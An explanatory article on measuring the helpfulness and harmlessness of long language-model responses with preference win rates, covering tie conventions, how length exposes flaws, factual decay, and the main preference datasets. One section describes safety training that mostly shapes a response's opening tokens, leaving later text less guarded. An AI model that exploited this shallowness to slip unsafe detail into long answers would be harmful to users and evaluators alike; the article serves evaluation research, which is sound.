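# Evaluating the alignment of long language model responses with preference win rates

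## What a preference win rate measures

A preference win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's response to a baseline's response. If the judge prefers the model's response on 60 prompts out of 100 and the baseline's on the other 40, the win rate is 60%. A tie counts as half a win unless stated otherwise. The baseline can be another model, an earlier version of the same model, a person or a stored text, and the judge can be a person or a program. Developers use win rates for tasks that have no single right answer, such as explaining a lease or writing a market report, and often publish them as evidence that a new training method has made a model more helpful or less harmful.

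### Alignment, preference pairs and judges

Alignment has wider meanings, but in work on win rates it usually means helpfulness and harmlessness as people judge them. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) describes a helpful output as one that addresses the user's underlying intent, gives information the user can act on and keeps to the scope of the question. A correct answer can still be unhelpful if it leaves things out, runs on too long or misreads the request. A harmless output avoids dangerous advice, toxic content, privacy violations and manipulation. Tests of harmlessness typically need prompts that invite a harmful response, because almost any two models are equally harmless on a request for something like a bread recipe.

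Developers train models towards both qualities with preference pairs. A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt, labelled to show which was preferred. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use many pairs to train a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. Training pushes the score of the preferred response above that of the rejected one (*Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, 2025). The developers then adjust the language model so that its responses earn high scores. A penalty keeps it close to the model they started from, which preserves its fluency (Wang, Lin and colleagues, *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, 2026). Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the language model on the pairs themselves, without a separate reward model.

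The same kind of comparison is used for testing because open-ended text has no answer key that would let a program mark it like a multiple-choice exam. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) point out that even metrics which compare a response with reference answers are problematic for open-ended instructions, because it is hard to collect references diverse enough to cover all the valid outputs. In *LongWriter-Zero*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write texts of thousands of words and likewise found it generally infeasible to mark long writing against a ground truth.

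A judge could instead score each response out of ten. Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *A safety realignment framework via subspace-oriented model fusion for large language models*, chose to compare pairs because they expected absolute scores to be unstable. Separate scores can also fail to distinguish between responses. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) tested both methods on the same pairs and found that separate scoring left 59.8% of them tied, while direct comparison left only 3.9%. However, the paper warns that comparison can amplify a judge's biases on some tasks. Comparison also doesn't measure absolute quality, since a response can win even when both are bad.

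What "preferred" means depends on the judge and the question. Human judges are expensive and disagree with one another. According to the documentation of AlpacaEval, a public benchmark for chat models, a thousand comparisons cost $300 with human judges and $13.60 with a judge based on the language model GPT-4. A single human annotator matched the majority of three others only 65.7% of the time. The wording of the question also matters. *MPO* (2025) instructs one judge to choose the more helpful response and "ignore other considerations such as harmlessness", and uses separate instructions to judge harmlessness. Two models compared this way have two win rates, which may favor different models.

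### The definition and its two properties

Let x be a prompt, y the evaluated model's response and y′ the baseline's response. Let p(x, y, y′) be the probability that the judge prefers y to y′. The win rate of model m over baseline b is then

win rate(m, b) = 100 × E[p(x, y, y′)]

where E is the average over prompts and over the responses that each model might give to them. Nobody can compute this average exactly. In practice the evaluator draws a sample of prompts, collects a response from each model, records the verdicts and takes their mean, which is the estimate that *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (2025) describes for human judges. The definition requires no theory of where preferences come from. In particular, as *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) notes, it does not need the Bradley–Terry model, a common formula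 for turning scores into preference probabilities.

Each comparison is worth one point, which is split in a tie, so p(x, y, y′) and p(x, y′, y) add up to 1. Swapping the two models therefore turns a score into 100% minus that score, and a model compared with itself must score 50%. Dubois and colleagues require any correction to a win rate to preserve both properties. Evaluators can also use these properties as a quick check of their setup. If they compare the baseline with a second sample of its own responses on many prompts and get 58%, the setup probably has a fault. For instance, the judge may favour whichever response comes first, and the script may always put the same side there.

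In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) set two conditions for an evaluation to respect the data that preference comparisons supply. First, with one prompt and one fixed response on each side, the evaluation must rise whenever the probability of being preferred rises. Second, it must weight every comparison by how often that prompt, response and baseline response occur. They prove that only a form of win rate, the average of p or of some strictly increasing function of p, meets both conditions. Ranking accuracy, a common alternative, measures how often a model ranks the preferred response in a stored pair above the rejected one. It fails the second condition because the model might hardly ever write either response.

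The result also matters for training. Zhang and Ranganath show that RLHF optimizes a version of the win rate, but improving DPO's objective does not necessarily raise the win rate. A developer who uses DPO therefore has to measure the win rate during training instead of inferring it from the loss. The proof takes the prompts and the judge as given, so if the judge prefers padded responses, padding will raise the win rate.

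### A concrete case: 805 instructions and one baseline

AlpacaEval shows the procedure in a simple form. It has a fixed set of 805 instructions, which its makers chose to represent what users typed into the web demo of an early chat model, Alpaca. The evaluator collects the new model's response to each instruction and pairs it with a stored response from the baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. The judge, also built on GPT-4 Turbo, receives the instruction and both responses in random order. It returns a probability and not a bare verdict, so a close call can count as 0.55 of a win. Two identical responses get half each. The mean over the 805 instructions is the win rate. (A later variant, the length-controlled win rate, estimates what the score would be if both responses were equally long.)

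A win rate depends on the baseline model as well as the model being tested. In the first version of AlpacaEval, GPT-4 scored 95.3% against text-davinci-003, a much weaker model. In the second version, which uses GPT-4 Turbo as the baseline and a new judge, Dubois and colleagues list GPT-4 at 23.6%.

Researchers still use AlpacaEval's instructions but change other parts of the benchmark, such as the baseline and the judge. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) compares each aligned model with its unaligned base model and uses GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. This is a sound way to isolate the effect of the training, but the results should not be compared with those on the public leaderboard, which was last updated in December 2024, according to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*. AlpacaEval's documentation advises against relying on the benchmark for decisions such as whether to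 release a model, in part because it does not measure the risks a model could cause. A high score is evidence that a model is helpful on simple requests but provides little evidence that it is harmless.

### Five ways to count a tie

Suppose a judge compares two models on 200 prompts and returns 104 wins, 30 ties and 66 losses for the evaluated model. Papers summarize such counts as a single score in at least five ways. The table's last column gives the score the evaluated model would get if the two models were evenly matched and still tied 30 times.

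| Rule | Calculation | Evaluated model | Baseline, by the same rule | Evenly matched models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins only | 104 / 200 | 52% | 33% | 42.5% |
| Ties as half | (104 + 15) / 200 | 59.5% | 40.5% | 50% |
| Ties dropped | 104 / 170 | 61.2% | 38.8% | 50% |
| Win or tie | (104 + 30) / 200 | 67% | 48% | 57.5% |
| Net score | (104 − 66) / 200 | +19 points | −19 points | 0 |

The same verdicts can give a win rate of 52% or 67%, depending on how ties are counted. A reader who takes 50% as break-even will think the model is barely ahead at 52% and far ahead at 67%. Only two of the rules for ties, counting a tie as half a win and dropping ties, keep both properties of the win rate.

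The most common convention counts a tie as half a win. *CoArena* (2026) calls this the standard approximation, *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) gives the formula as (W + 0.5T)/n, and Wu and colleagues use it for long-form writing. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), which ranks AI research agents by their task scores, counts only wins. This has little effect on its results because only 4 of 168 pairs on one benchmark and 6 of 189 on the other are tied. *STARS* (2025) divides wins by wins plus losses and instructs the judge never to declare a tie.

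Readers need to take more care with the remaining two rules. Wang and colleagues report a "Win–Tie rate", the percentage of prompts on which GPT-4 rated their method's response as better than or equal to the baseline's. Their lowest rate is 59.3%, so in that comparison the method lost on 40.7% of prompts. If more than 18.6% of the prompts were ties, it lost more often than it won.

Yi and colleagues call the net score a preference rate, and *Stream Aligner* (2025) calls it a "win rate". Mistaking a net score for an ordinary win rate understates the model's performance. On BeaverTails, a set of questions about harmful topics, a safety-trained model in Yi and colleagues' study has a harmlessness rate of 52.78%, which as an ordinary win rate would be close to a draw with the base model. Halving a net score and adding 50 gives the half-credit win rate, here 76.4%. After further training on mathematics,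 the same model's net score fell to −19.57%, or a win rate of 40.2%. Wins-only and win-or-tie figures can be converted to half-credit win rates only if the paper also reports the number of ties, so it is safest to report wins, ties and losses.

Papers also differ in what they count as a tie. Many evaluators run each comparison twice, swapping the positions of the responses, and sometimes the verdict flips. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) records a flip as a tie, while *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) discards the comparison and counts only wins. *CoArena*'s rating counts a verdict that both responses are unacceptable as a tie. That is reasonable for ranking, but in a harmlessness test it would give two dangerous responses the same result as two safe ones. People and programs also differ in how readily they choose a tie. The human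 annotators in Wu and colleagues' study tended to do so when the differences were subtle, which slightly lowered the model's win rate.

Some evaluations let the judge rate how much better one response is than the other. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) uses a five-point scale that runs from "significantly better" to a tie, and averages the scores. The average depends on both how often a model wins and how clearly it wins, so it is not the share of prompts the model won.

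### How long a long response is

In these tests, a long response has at least several hundred tokens, and its quality depends on the whole document as well as on individual statements. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, about three quarters of an English word.

By that measure, the responses in most of the familiar test sets are short. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured response length in seven collections that researchers use to check automatic judges and reward models. The mean was 194.0 tokens, or about 145 words, in MT-Bench, which contains multi-turn conversations, and 194.8 tokens in RewardBench, which contains preference pairs for testing reward models. Half of the responses in RewardBench have 115 tokens or fewer. JudgeBench has the longest responses of the seven, with a mean of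 446 tokens. AlpacaEval is near the border between short and long. Its prompts average 165 characters, according to the documentation of EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit, and the GPT-4 Turbo baseline's responses average 2,049 characters, or roughly 500 tokens.

Current long-form sets involve much longer texts. In Arena-Write, a set of 100 writing prompts assembled by Wu and colleagues, 40% of the prompts require more than 2,000 words, or upwards of 2,700 tokens. Documents in LongJudgeBench, which Chen and colleagues built from six datasets, average 9,249.7 tokens, or close to 7,000 words. The average is about 3,050 tokens for step-by-step reasoning, 3,500 for pairs of creative texts, and 28,760 for scientific surveys. A typical document in LongJudgeBench is nearly fifty times as long as a typical response in MT-Bench or RewardBench, so a judge's good results on those older sets are weak evidence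 that its verdicts on a full report will match people's.

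## Why a long response is a stricter test than a short answer

A test is strict if it is likely to expose a given weakness in a model. A long response has more places for a flaw than a short one, and it has to meet requirements that don't apply to a single paragraph. It also calls for facts that the model recalls less reliably, and it continues far past the opening words, where some safety training has most of its effect. Experiments support all four points, although many of them used small or older models, or responses of only a few hundred words. For some kinds of error, a short answer is the stricter test.

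### More places to fail

Suppose each 100-token stretch of a model's output has a 1% chance of containing a serious flaw, such as a false central claim or a piece of dangerous advice. A 200-token answer has two stretches, so its chance of having no serious flaws is 0.99², or about 98%. A 9,000-token report has 90 stretches, so its chance is 0.99⁹⁰, or about 40%.

Length can also make it easier to tell two models apart. Suppose a second model has a 2% chance of a flaw per stretch, and a judge prefers a clean response to a flawed one and otherwise declares a tie. The better model's win rate is then 50% plus half the difference between the two models' shares of clean responses.

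| Response length | Clean responses, 1% model | Clean responses, 2% model | Win rate of the 1% model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 98.0% | 96.0% | 51.0% |
| 1,000 tokens | 90.4% | 81.7% | 54.4% |
| 9,000 tokens | 40.5% | 16.2% | 62.1% |
| 50,000 tokens | 0.7% | under 0.1% | 50.3% |

When one model makes twice as many serious errors as another, the win rate stays close to 50% on short answers but clearly favors the better model at 9,000 tokens. By 50,000 tokens, almost every response has a flaw, so a judge that checks only whether a response has no flaws can no longer tell the models apart and would have to count the flaws or weigh their severity.

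The calculation assumes that flaws occur independently and that the risk is the same in every stretch. Both assumptions are doubtful, and dropping them can raise or lower the share of clean reports. If the risk is zero on half of the prompts and 2% per stretch on the other half, 98% of short answers are still clean, but the share of clean 9,000-token reports rises from 40% to 58%. If the risk instead climbs steadily from 1% at the start of a report to 2% at the end, only about 26% of reports are clean.

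Errors in real responses do cluster. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, had GPT-4o write paragraphs in reply to open-ended requests, such as a request for a person's biography. The model then split each paragraph into separate claims and marked the ones that were vital to the request. The average response had 11.3 vital claims, and reference sources supported 82.7% of them. If errors were independent, about 12% of responses would have every vital claim right. The actual share was 47%. (Some of this gap arises because the number of vital claims varies from response to response.)

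Errors might cluster because one causes the next, or because some subjects are harder for the model. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, found little sign that one error caused the next in biographies written by GPT-4o. A fact was slightly more likely to be wrong if the one before it was wrong, with a correlation of about 0.1, and the correlation was close to zero for facts further apart. They also made a correct opening sentence false, such as by altering a date of birth, and had the model continue the biography. The rest was 91.2% accurate after the false opening and 90.8% accurate after the true one.

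Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, found instead that errors in a long answer made later errors more likely. They gave more than 50 models tasks in which every part of a long answer has exactly one correct value. One task is to write out the complement of a DNA sequence, swapping A with T and C with G. An early mistake doesn't change the correct later letters, so the researchers could edit a model's partial answer and observe the effect on the next letter. The share of errors in the whole preceding answer had about twice the effect of the share in the last ten letters, and adding errors did more damage than correcting them did good. Length separately reduced accuracy, but 95% of the loss occurred within the first 67 letters.

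These findings are compatible because Zhao and colleagues altered one sentence in a biography of about 60 facts, while Amit and colleagues varied the accuracy of everything written so far. A single mistake in a report may therefore do little harm to the rest, but an early section full of mistakes could lower the quality of later ones. The DNA task is also very different from ordinary prose. The 40% figure is best read as an illustration of how quickly small risks add up, and an evaluator who wants the real figure for a model has to count its flawed documents.

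### Demands that only a whole document makes

A long response can fail in ways that a short answer cannot. Chen and colleagues list failures of overall organization, consistency between sections, and coverage and depth across several subtopics. The number of possible inconsistencies grows fastest with length, because any two statements can conflict. An answer with 5 facts contains 10 pairs that could conflict, while a biography with 60 contains 1,770.

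Researchers have built separate tests for these demands. LongGenBench, a 2024 benchmark, sets writing tasks with many required parts and measures how many the model completes and how closely the text follows the specific instructions, according to *LongDPO* (Ping, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). HelloBench, from the same year, also tests the generation of long text. According to *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026), the two benchmarks showed that models' long outputs contained local incoherence and internal contradictions. The models tested in 2024 are now several generations old, so these results are more useful as a list of things to check than as a description of current systems.

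Keeping to a requested length is a separate requirement. A response that stops at 2,000 words when the user asked for 6,000 can fail the request even if every page is excellent. LongBench-Write, the test set released with the LongWriter models, gives each response a length score for how closely it matches the requested length and a quality score assigned by GPT-4o. Ping and colleagues report both scores for two LongWriter models, one built on Llama (8 billion parameters) and one on Qwen (7 billion).

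| Words requested | Llama: length | Llama: quality | Qwen: length | Qwen: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500 | 88.1 | 86.0 | 90.8 | 88.0 |
| 500 to 2,000 | 74.5 | 86.9 | 84.4 | 89.4 |
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 89.1 | 88.3 | 84.2 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 to 20,000 | 80.8 | 79.2 | 58.7 | 78.1 |

Both models have their lowest quality scores on the longest requests. But scores don't fall steadily as requests get longer, since the Llama model's lowest length score is for texts of 500 to 2,000 words. Further training can also raise scores on the longest requests. After Ping and colleagues trained the Qwen model on preferences between individual sections of text, its scores on these requests rose to 71.1 for length and 85.4 for quality.

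Coverage is harder to test, since a judge has to notice what is missing. The benchmark ProxyQA pairs each broad question with a set of specific questions that a thorough response should let a reader answer. A second model answers the specific questions from the response, and the score is the share it gets right. *From General to Targeted Rewards* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports scores from 18% to 32% for six open models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. The method penalizes omissions, which a check of the stated facts would miss. But it also depends on someone's prior view of what belongs in the response, so a good report with a different emphasis can lose marks.

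### Factual accuracy as a response grows

Factual precision is the share of a response's factual statements that reliable sources support. Zhao and colleagues measured how it changes with length by asking GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people at five lengths, from 100 to 500 words. They split each response into single facts and checked every fact against Wikipedia and then, if necessary, Google results. This automatic check agreed with human annotators on 89% of facts. Precision was 94.5% at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For 140 other subjects, such as viruses and scientific concepts, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

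The share of false facts in the biographies rose by four points, from 5.5% at 100 words to 9.5% at 500 words. If the number of facts per word stays the same, a 500-word biography has between eight and nine times as many false statements as a 100-word one.

Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations for the decline. The experiment with the false opening sentence counted against the idea that errors spread through a response. To test whether a long preceding text itself lowers accuracy, they had GPT-4o write about a person's early life at various lengths and then write 200 words on the person's career. The career section was 92.5% accurate after about 100 words of earlier text and 92.3% accurate after about 400. The third explanation, "facts exhaustion", is that the model uses its most reliable knowledge first and then falls back on less reliable details. To test this, they compared 400-word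 texts on a single topic with 400-word texts split between two topics, combining the results so that both conditions covered the same topics equally. For early life and career, precision was 86.0% with one topic per text and 88.3% with two. For early life and personal life, it was 82.5% and 85.4%. They concluded that facts exhaustion is the main cause of the decline.

The need to search for more to say can't be the only cause of errors in long responses. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) removed that need by fixing the facts in advance. They asked 16 models five factual questions on each of 600 topics, either separately or in one long query. Almost all the models were more accurate when the questions came separately. Within the long responses, accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first fact requested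 to 30.1% for the fifth, which the researchers attribute to the load of handling several requests at once. However, between 73% and 78% of the facts received the same verdict in both formats, and the models were wrong both times more often than they were right both times. Most of the errors came from facts the models didn't know, whichever format was used. The models were small (1 to 12 billion parameters), and larger ones may handle five questions more easily.

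An evaluator can't infer which of two models is more accurate from the length of their responses. *Beyond Precision* (2026) looked at how precision trades off against recall, the share of relevant facts that a response includes. It found a visible trade-off only in the overly long responses of one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and concluded that longer text is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for better factuality. This doesn't contradict Zhao and colleagues, who varied the length within one model.

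No experiment described here measured the precision of reports of several thousand words. GPT-4o is also an old model, and in these tests it wrote from memory. Exhaustion may affect a system less if it looks up sources as it writes, because it can find new facts when its own knowledge runs out. If exhaustion is the main cause, the strictest tests of factual accuracy are prompts that ask for a long response on a narrow subject. A survey of twenty topics at the same length would be less strict, because the model could keep to the facts it knows best.

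### Safety training and the opening tokens

Length matters for harmlessness as well. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared safety-trained models from the Llama and Gemma families with the base models they came from. They supplied both versions of a model with the same harmful text and measured how differently the two predicted each next token. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. At a given position in the text it is

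KL = Σ P(t) log [P(t) / Q(t)]

where P(t) is the probability that the trained model gives to token t, Q(t) is the probability that the base model gives to it, and the sum runs over all possible next tokens. It is zero when the two models make identical predictions. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. Safety training had mainly changed how a response begins, which in practice means whether it opens with a refusal.

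Qi and colleagues attribute this to the training data. People who write training examples rarely begin a harmful answer and then break it off. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal hardly ever produces the later text that would earn a penalty. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) gives the more general reason that early tokens receive a stronger training signal because they influence every later prediction. The data must be at least part of the cause, because Qi and colleagues extended the effect to later tokens by training on examples in which a response starts badly and then recovers.

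A harmlessness test with short responses therefore covers mainly the part of the response that this kind of training changed most. Applying this result to long documents is an inference, though, because the experiment used requests that were harmful from the outset. It didn't measure how often a report on a legitimate subject, such as pesticide regulation, drifts into dangerous detail halfway through.

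Later work has qualified the finding and in some cases changed the training. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) accepts that the evidence fits shallow alignment in selected models and settings, but says it doesn't establish that post-training changes only style. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, trained three models on preference pairs ordered from easy to hard and report that the safety effect extended beyond the first few tokens. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trained models to reason about safety and found high divergence from the base model throughout responses to safety prompts, with little change on general prompts. Divergence shows only that training changed the predictions, so neither result shows that the later parts of a response are safe without a check of the text itself.

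A model's internal states may also reflect a problem in its response that the model does not correct. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that models' internal states distinguished harmful from harmless text more clearly the further a harmful response had gone. The distinction was strong at tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn, which the researchers inserted into the text, but much weaker at the words the model had generated.

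OpenAI has moved away from training centred on refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, used for GPT-5, that scores the whole final response from 0 to 1 for safety and for helpfulness, then multiplies the two scores. A response with 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety scores 0.45, less than a fully safe response with 0.6 for helpfulness. A clearly unsafe response scores 0, however helpful it is. In a controlled comparison on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, the method produced safer responses to ambiguous requests than refusal training did, and about equally safe responses to plainly malicious ones.

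The concentration in early tokens may thus be weaker in newer models than in those of 2024. But this kind of training makes it more important to read the whole response. A model that partially answers a sensitive question can give a safe overview followed by unsafe details, which a reader can't detect from the first sentence.

### Where a short answer is stricter

If someone asks how many planets the solar system has, the answer "nine" is wrong. A paragraph that makes the same error but correctly names the planets and describes their orbits is still mostly true. Wanner and colleagues tested how much such an error lowers factual precision. They took paragraph-length responses to 6,733 queries and had a model falsify the most important piece of information in each. On queries with one correct answer, average precision fell only from 82.6% to 76.6%. Removing that information instead of falsifying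 it had no effect on precision, which was 82.8%.

This happens because those responses contained about 22 claims each, so one false claim lowers the score by between four and five points. In a report with 500 claims, it would lower the score by 0.2 points. A judge that forms an overall impression of a long text could also give too little weight to a false claim, and one that favours longer text for its own sake would make the problem worse. Counting only the vital claims helps on questions with a single answer, where it widened the drop to 24 points, from 72.8% to 48.7%. On open-ended requests, the drop was still only about seven points because more of the claims were vital. An evaluator who cares about correctness should therefore include some questions with short, checkable answers alongside the long tasks.

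### Flaws that a win rate can miss

A win rate measures a model only relative to the baseline. In the earlier calculation, the better model wins 62% of comparisons at 9,000 tokens, even though 60% of its reports contain a serious flaw. Longer tasks are harder for the baseline too, so a model's win rate doesn't necessarily fall as tasks get longer. The share of responses with a serious flaw is worth reporting alongside the win rate, particularly for harmlessness.

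The strictness of the test also depends on the judge. A long report is harder than a paragraph both to write well and to judge, and a flaw that the judge overlooks has no effect on the result. If the judge notices only one flaw in ten, the 62% win rate in the example falls to about 54%. When Huang and colleagues planted errors in responses of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, GPT-4o generally caught fewer of them in longer responses.

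Omissions are especially easy to overlook. Guo and colleagues trained their six models in two ways, once with rewards from a checklist of specific questions and once with rewards from a language model's general assessment of each response. Coverage on ProxyQA rose in all six models with the checklist and fell in all six with the general assessment, in one case from 27.0% to 16.7%. A win rate based on the same general assessment might well have risen despite this loss of content.

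## The standard helpfulness and harmlessness datasets

Researchers who test models for helpfulness and harmlessness often take their prompts, and sometimes their judge, from a few public sets of preference pairs. Five widely used sets are HH-RLHF, BeaverTails, PKU-SafeRLHF, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer3. Most of their responses are short, and the available averages range from about 70 tokens to a little over 400. Depending on the set, the "chosen" response may be the more helpful of the two, the less harmful, or the one GPT-4 scored higher.

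### HH-RLHF: two separate collections

HH-RLHF comes from Anthropic, and "HH" stands for "helpful and harmless". *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how crowdworkers held text conversations with Anthropic's models, nearly all of which had 52 billion parameters. At each turn, the worker saw two responses and picked one, and the conversation continued from there.

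For the helpfulness collection, workers asked for help with any text task and picked the more helpful and honest response. For the harmlessness collection, they tried to provoke a model into harmful behaviour (red-teaming) and picked the *more harmful* response. The published data lists the other response as "chosen". The researchers mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant and didn't expect them to do much fact-checking. They noticed that workers often preferred responses containing links that didn't work.

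Red-team conversations in HH-RLHF tend to deteriorate because workers always picked the worse response. A prompt in the dataset is often a conversation already in progress, so a new model may have to continue a dialogue in which a 2022 model has already given harmful advice. This tests whether the new model can recover, but not how it would have answered the opening question. Bai and colleagues say the design suited their study of bad behaviour but was probably not ideal for teaching good behaviour, and they advise others to let conversations move in the better direction.

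Each pair in HH-RLHF is labeled for either helpfulness or harmlessness, so developers can train on either half alone. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, describes one type of model trained only on the helpfulness data and another trained on both halves. The halves favor different responses. When Bai and colleagues trained preference models (their term for reward models) mainly on one quality, the models did much worse than chance at predicting labels for the other.

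The researchers collected the data in three rounds. The first used an early model and produced 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. In the second, workers saw only the responses that a preference model had picked as the best of several candidates, usually 16. This round added 52,000 helpfulness comparisons and 2,000 harmlessness comparisons. The third used models trained with RLHF and added 22,000 helpfulness comparisons and none for harmlessness. Almost all the harmlessness comparisons therefore come from the weakest model in the project.

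Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers preferred the same response in only about 63% of roughly 320 examples, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

### BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF: two labels on the same pair

In *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) at Peking University had the same responses labelled for both helpfulness and harmlessness. They took opening questions mainly from red-team conversations that Anthropic had published, and had Alpaca-7B, a small early chat model, answer each one several times. Crowdworkers first marked each question-answer pair as safe or unsafe, checking 14 categories of harm such as privacy violation, self-harm and animal abuse. The crowdworkers then ranked the answers to each question by helpfulness and, separately, by harmlessness.

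The helpfulness ranking does not account for harm, so accurate instructions for making an illegal drug count as helpful. The harmlessness ranking always places a safe answer above an unsafe one. Because workers judged the question and the answer together, a good answer to a hostile question counts as safe.

The larger of the two BeaverTails releases has 333,963 safety labels for 99,734 distinct question–answer pairs, because several workers labelled each pair. Workers gave the same safety label 81.7% of the time, but agreed less often about which of two answers was more helpful (62.4%) or more harmless (60.9%).

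Such low agreement limits how well any judge can match the labels. Suppose that two workers drawn at random agree on a share A of pairs. Even a judge that always picked the response most workers preferred would match a single worker's label at most

(1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

of the time. For A = 0.624 the limit is about 75%. Ji and colleagues nevertheless report 78.1% accuracy for a reward model on held-out helpfulness labels. That figure comes from the smaller release, in which only one worker labelled each answer, so the labels there may have been more consistent. The model may also have learned individual workers' habits, which would raise its accuracy without making it a better judge of what people in general prefer.

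*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) extends the design to 19 harm categories and three levels of severity. It defines minor harm as slight and manageable without outside help, moderate harm as requiring professionals or the authorities, and severe harm as affecting whole groups and taking national or international resources to repair. Annotators saw GPT-4's suggested labels and reasoning before they decided, which may account for some of the 82.3% agreement between crowdworkers and GPT-4.

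The two labels can disagree, for example when a user asks for a list of English swear words. Suppose response A lists ten common ones and explains which are strongest, while response B politely declines and offers mild exclamations instead.

| Question put to the annotator | Preferred response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which is more helpful? | A | It answers the question |
| Which is more harmless? | B | The PKU-SafeRLHF guidelines class a plain list of swear words as unsafe |

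In HH-RLHF, this pair would have only one of the two labels, depending on whether the worker was red-teaming or asking for help. Someone learning English might see no harm in A. On prompts like this, a high harmlessness win rate partly reflects how readily a model refuses.

PKU-SafeRLHF also includes a single overall preference for each pair, for which annotators had to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness themselves. Models trained on the separate labels did better. One of them beat its untrained version 94.0% of the time on harmlessness and 87.4% on helpfulness, compared with 88.6% and 84.3% for a model trained on the single label. The training methods also differed, so the labels may not explain the whole gap.

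### UltraFeedback and HelpSteer3: mainly helpfulness

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan et al., 2023) used GPT-4 instead of human annotators. The dataset contains 63,967 instructions from six public datasets, each with responses from four models drawn at random from a pool of 17. GPT-4 read the four responses together and scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, but not harmlessness, giving reasons for its scores. Users of the dataset compare the scores to form preference pairs.

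To test how well these scores match human preferences, Cui and colleagues trained a reward model on UltraFeedback alone. It picked the response that people preferred in 66.7% of pairs from the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF, and in 65% to 68% of pairs from three other human-labelled sets. Adding human-labelled data to the training raised the HH-RLHF figure to 71.0%. Even 66.7% is a respectable result, since Anthropic's researchers agreed with the HH-RLHF workers only 63% of the time.

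Wu, Ren and colleagues (2026) point out in *COIG-P* that a dataset with a single labeller inherits that labeller's biases. GPT-4 was also one of the 17 models in the pool, so it sometimes scored its own responses. For their Chinese preference dataset, Wu and colleagues used eight scoring models and avoided having any of them score its own responses.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) went back to human labels. Three to five people compared each pair of responses, chose from six options ranging from the first being "much better" to the second being "much better", and justified their choice in a sentence or two. Annotators needed a relevant degree for science questions, work experience for programming and fluency for other languages. They could search the web but not use language models.

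Agreement among HelpSteer3's annotators, measured by weighted Cohen's kappa, was 0.89, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers calculated this after keeping only the three closest judgements on each pair and discarding pairs on which even those three differed widely, so it can't be compared with the 63% for HH-RLHF. They also removed potentially unsafe prompts and responses, which makes the dataset unsuitable for testing harmlessness.

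### Size and length compared

| Dataset | Size | Labeller | Label | Average response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, helpfulness | 124,503 pairs | Crowdworkers | More helpful response | 85 tokens chosen, 77 rejected |
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness | 44,849 pairs | Crowdworkers | Less harmful response | 39 tokens chosen, 50 rejected |
| BeaverTails | 361,903 comparisons for each quality | Crowdworkers | Separate rankings, safe or unsafe, 14 harm categories | 61 words, or about 80 tokens (smaller release) |
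| PKU-SafeRLHF | 166,800 pairs | People assisted by GPT-4 | Separate and overall preferences, 19 harm categories, 3 severity levels | No average reported; limit of 512 tokens |
| UltraFeedback | 255,864 responses | GPT-4 | Four scores from 1 to 5 | 305 tokens |
| HelpSteer3 | 40,476 pairs | Three to five people per pair | Direction and strength of preference | 1,695 characters, or about 420 tokens |

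The HH-RLHF lengths come from token counts of the training data in *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024). The paper reports averages for the full training set and its helpfulness subset, and the harmlessness figures follow by subtraction. Programs differ in how they split text into tokens, so small differences between rows mean little.

In HH-RLHF, the preferred response is on average 8 tokens longer than the rejected one in the helpfulness half and 11 tokens shorter in the harmlessness half. A judge that simply favoured longer responses would therefore tend to do better than chance on helpfulness and worse than chance on harmlessness.

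The responses in all these datasets are far shorter than a report. The average document in LongJudgeBench is about 130 times as long as the average response in HH-RLHF and 22 times as long as the average in HelpSteer3.

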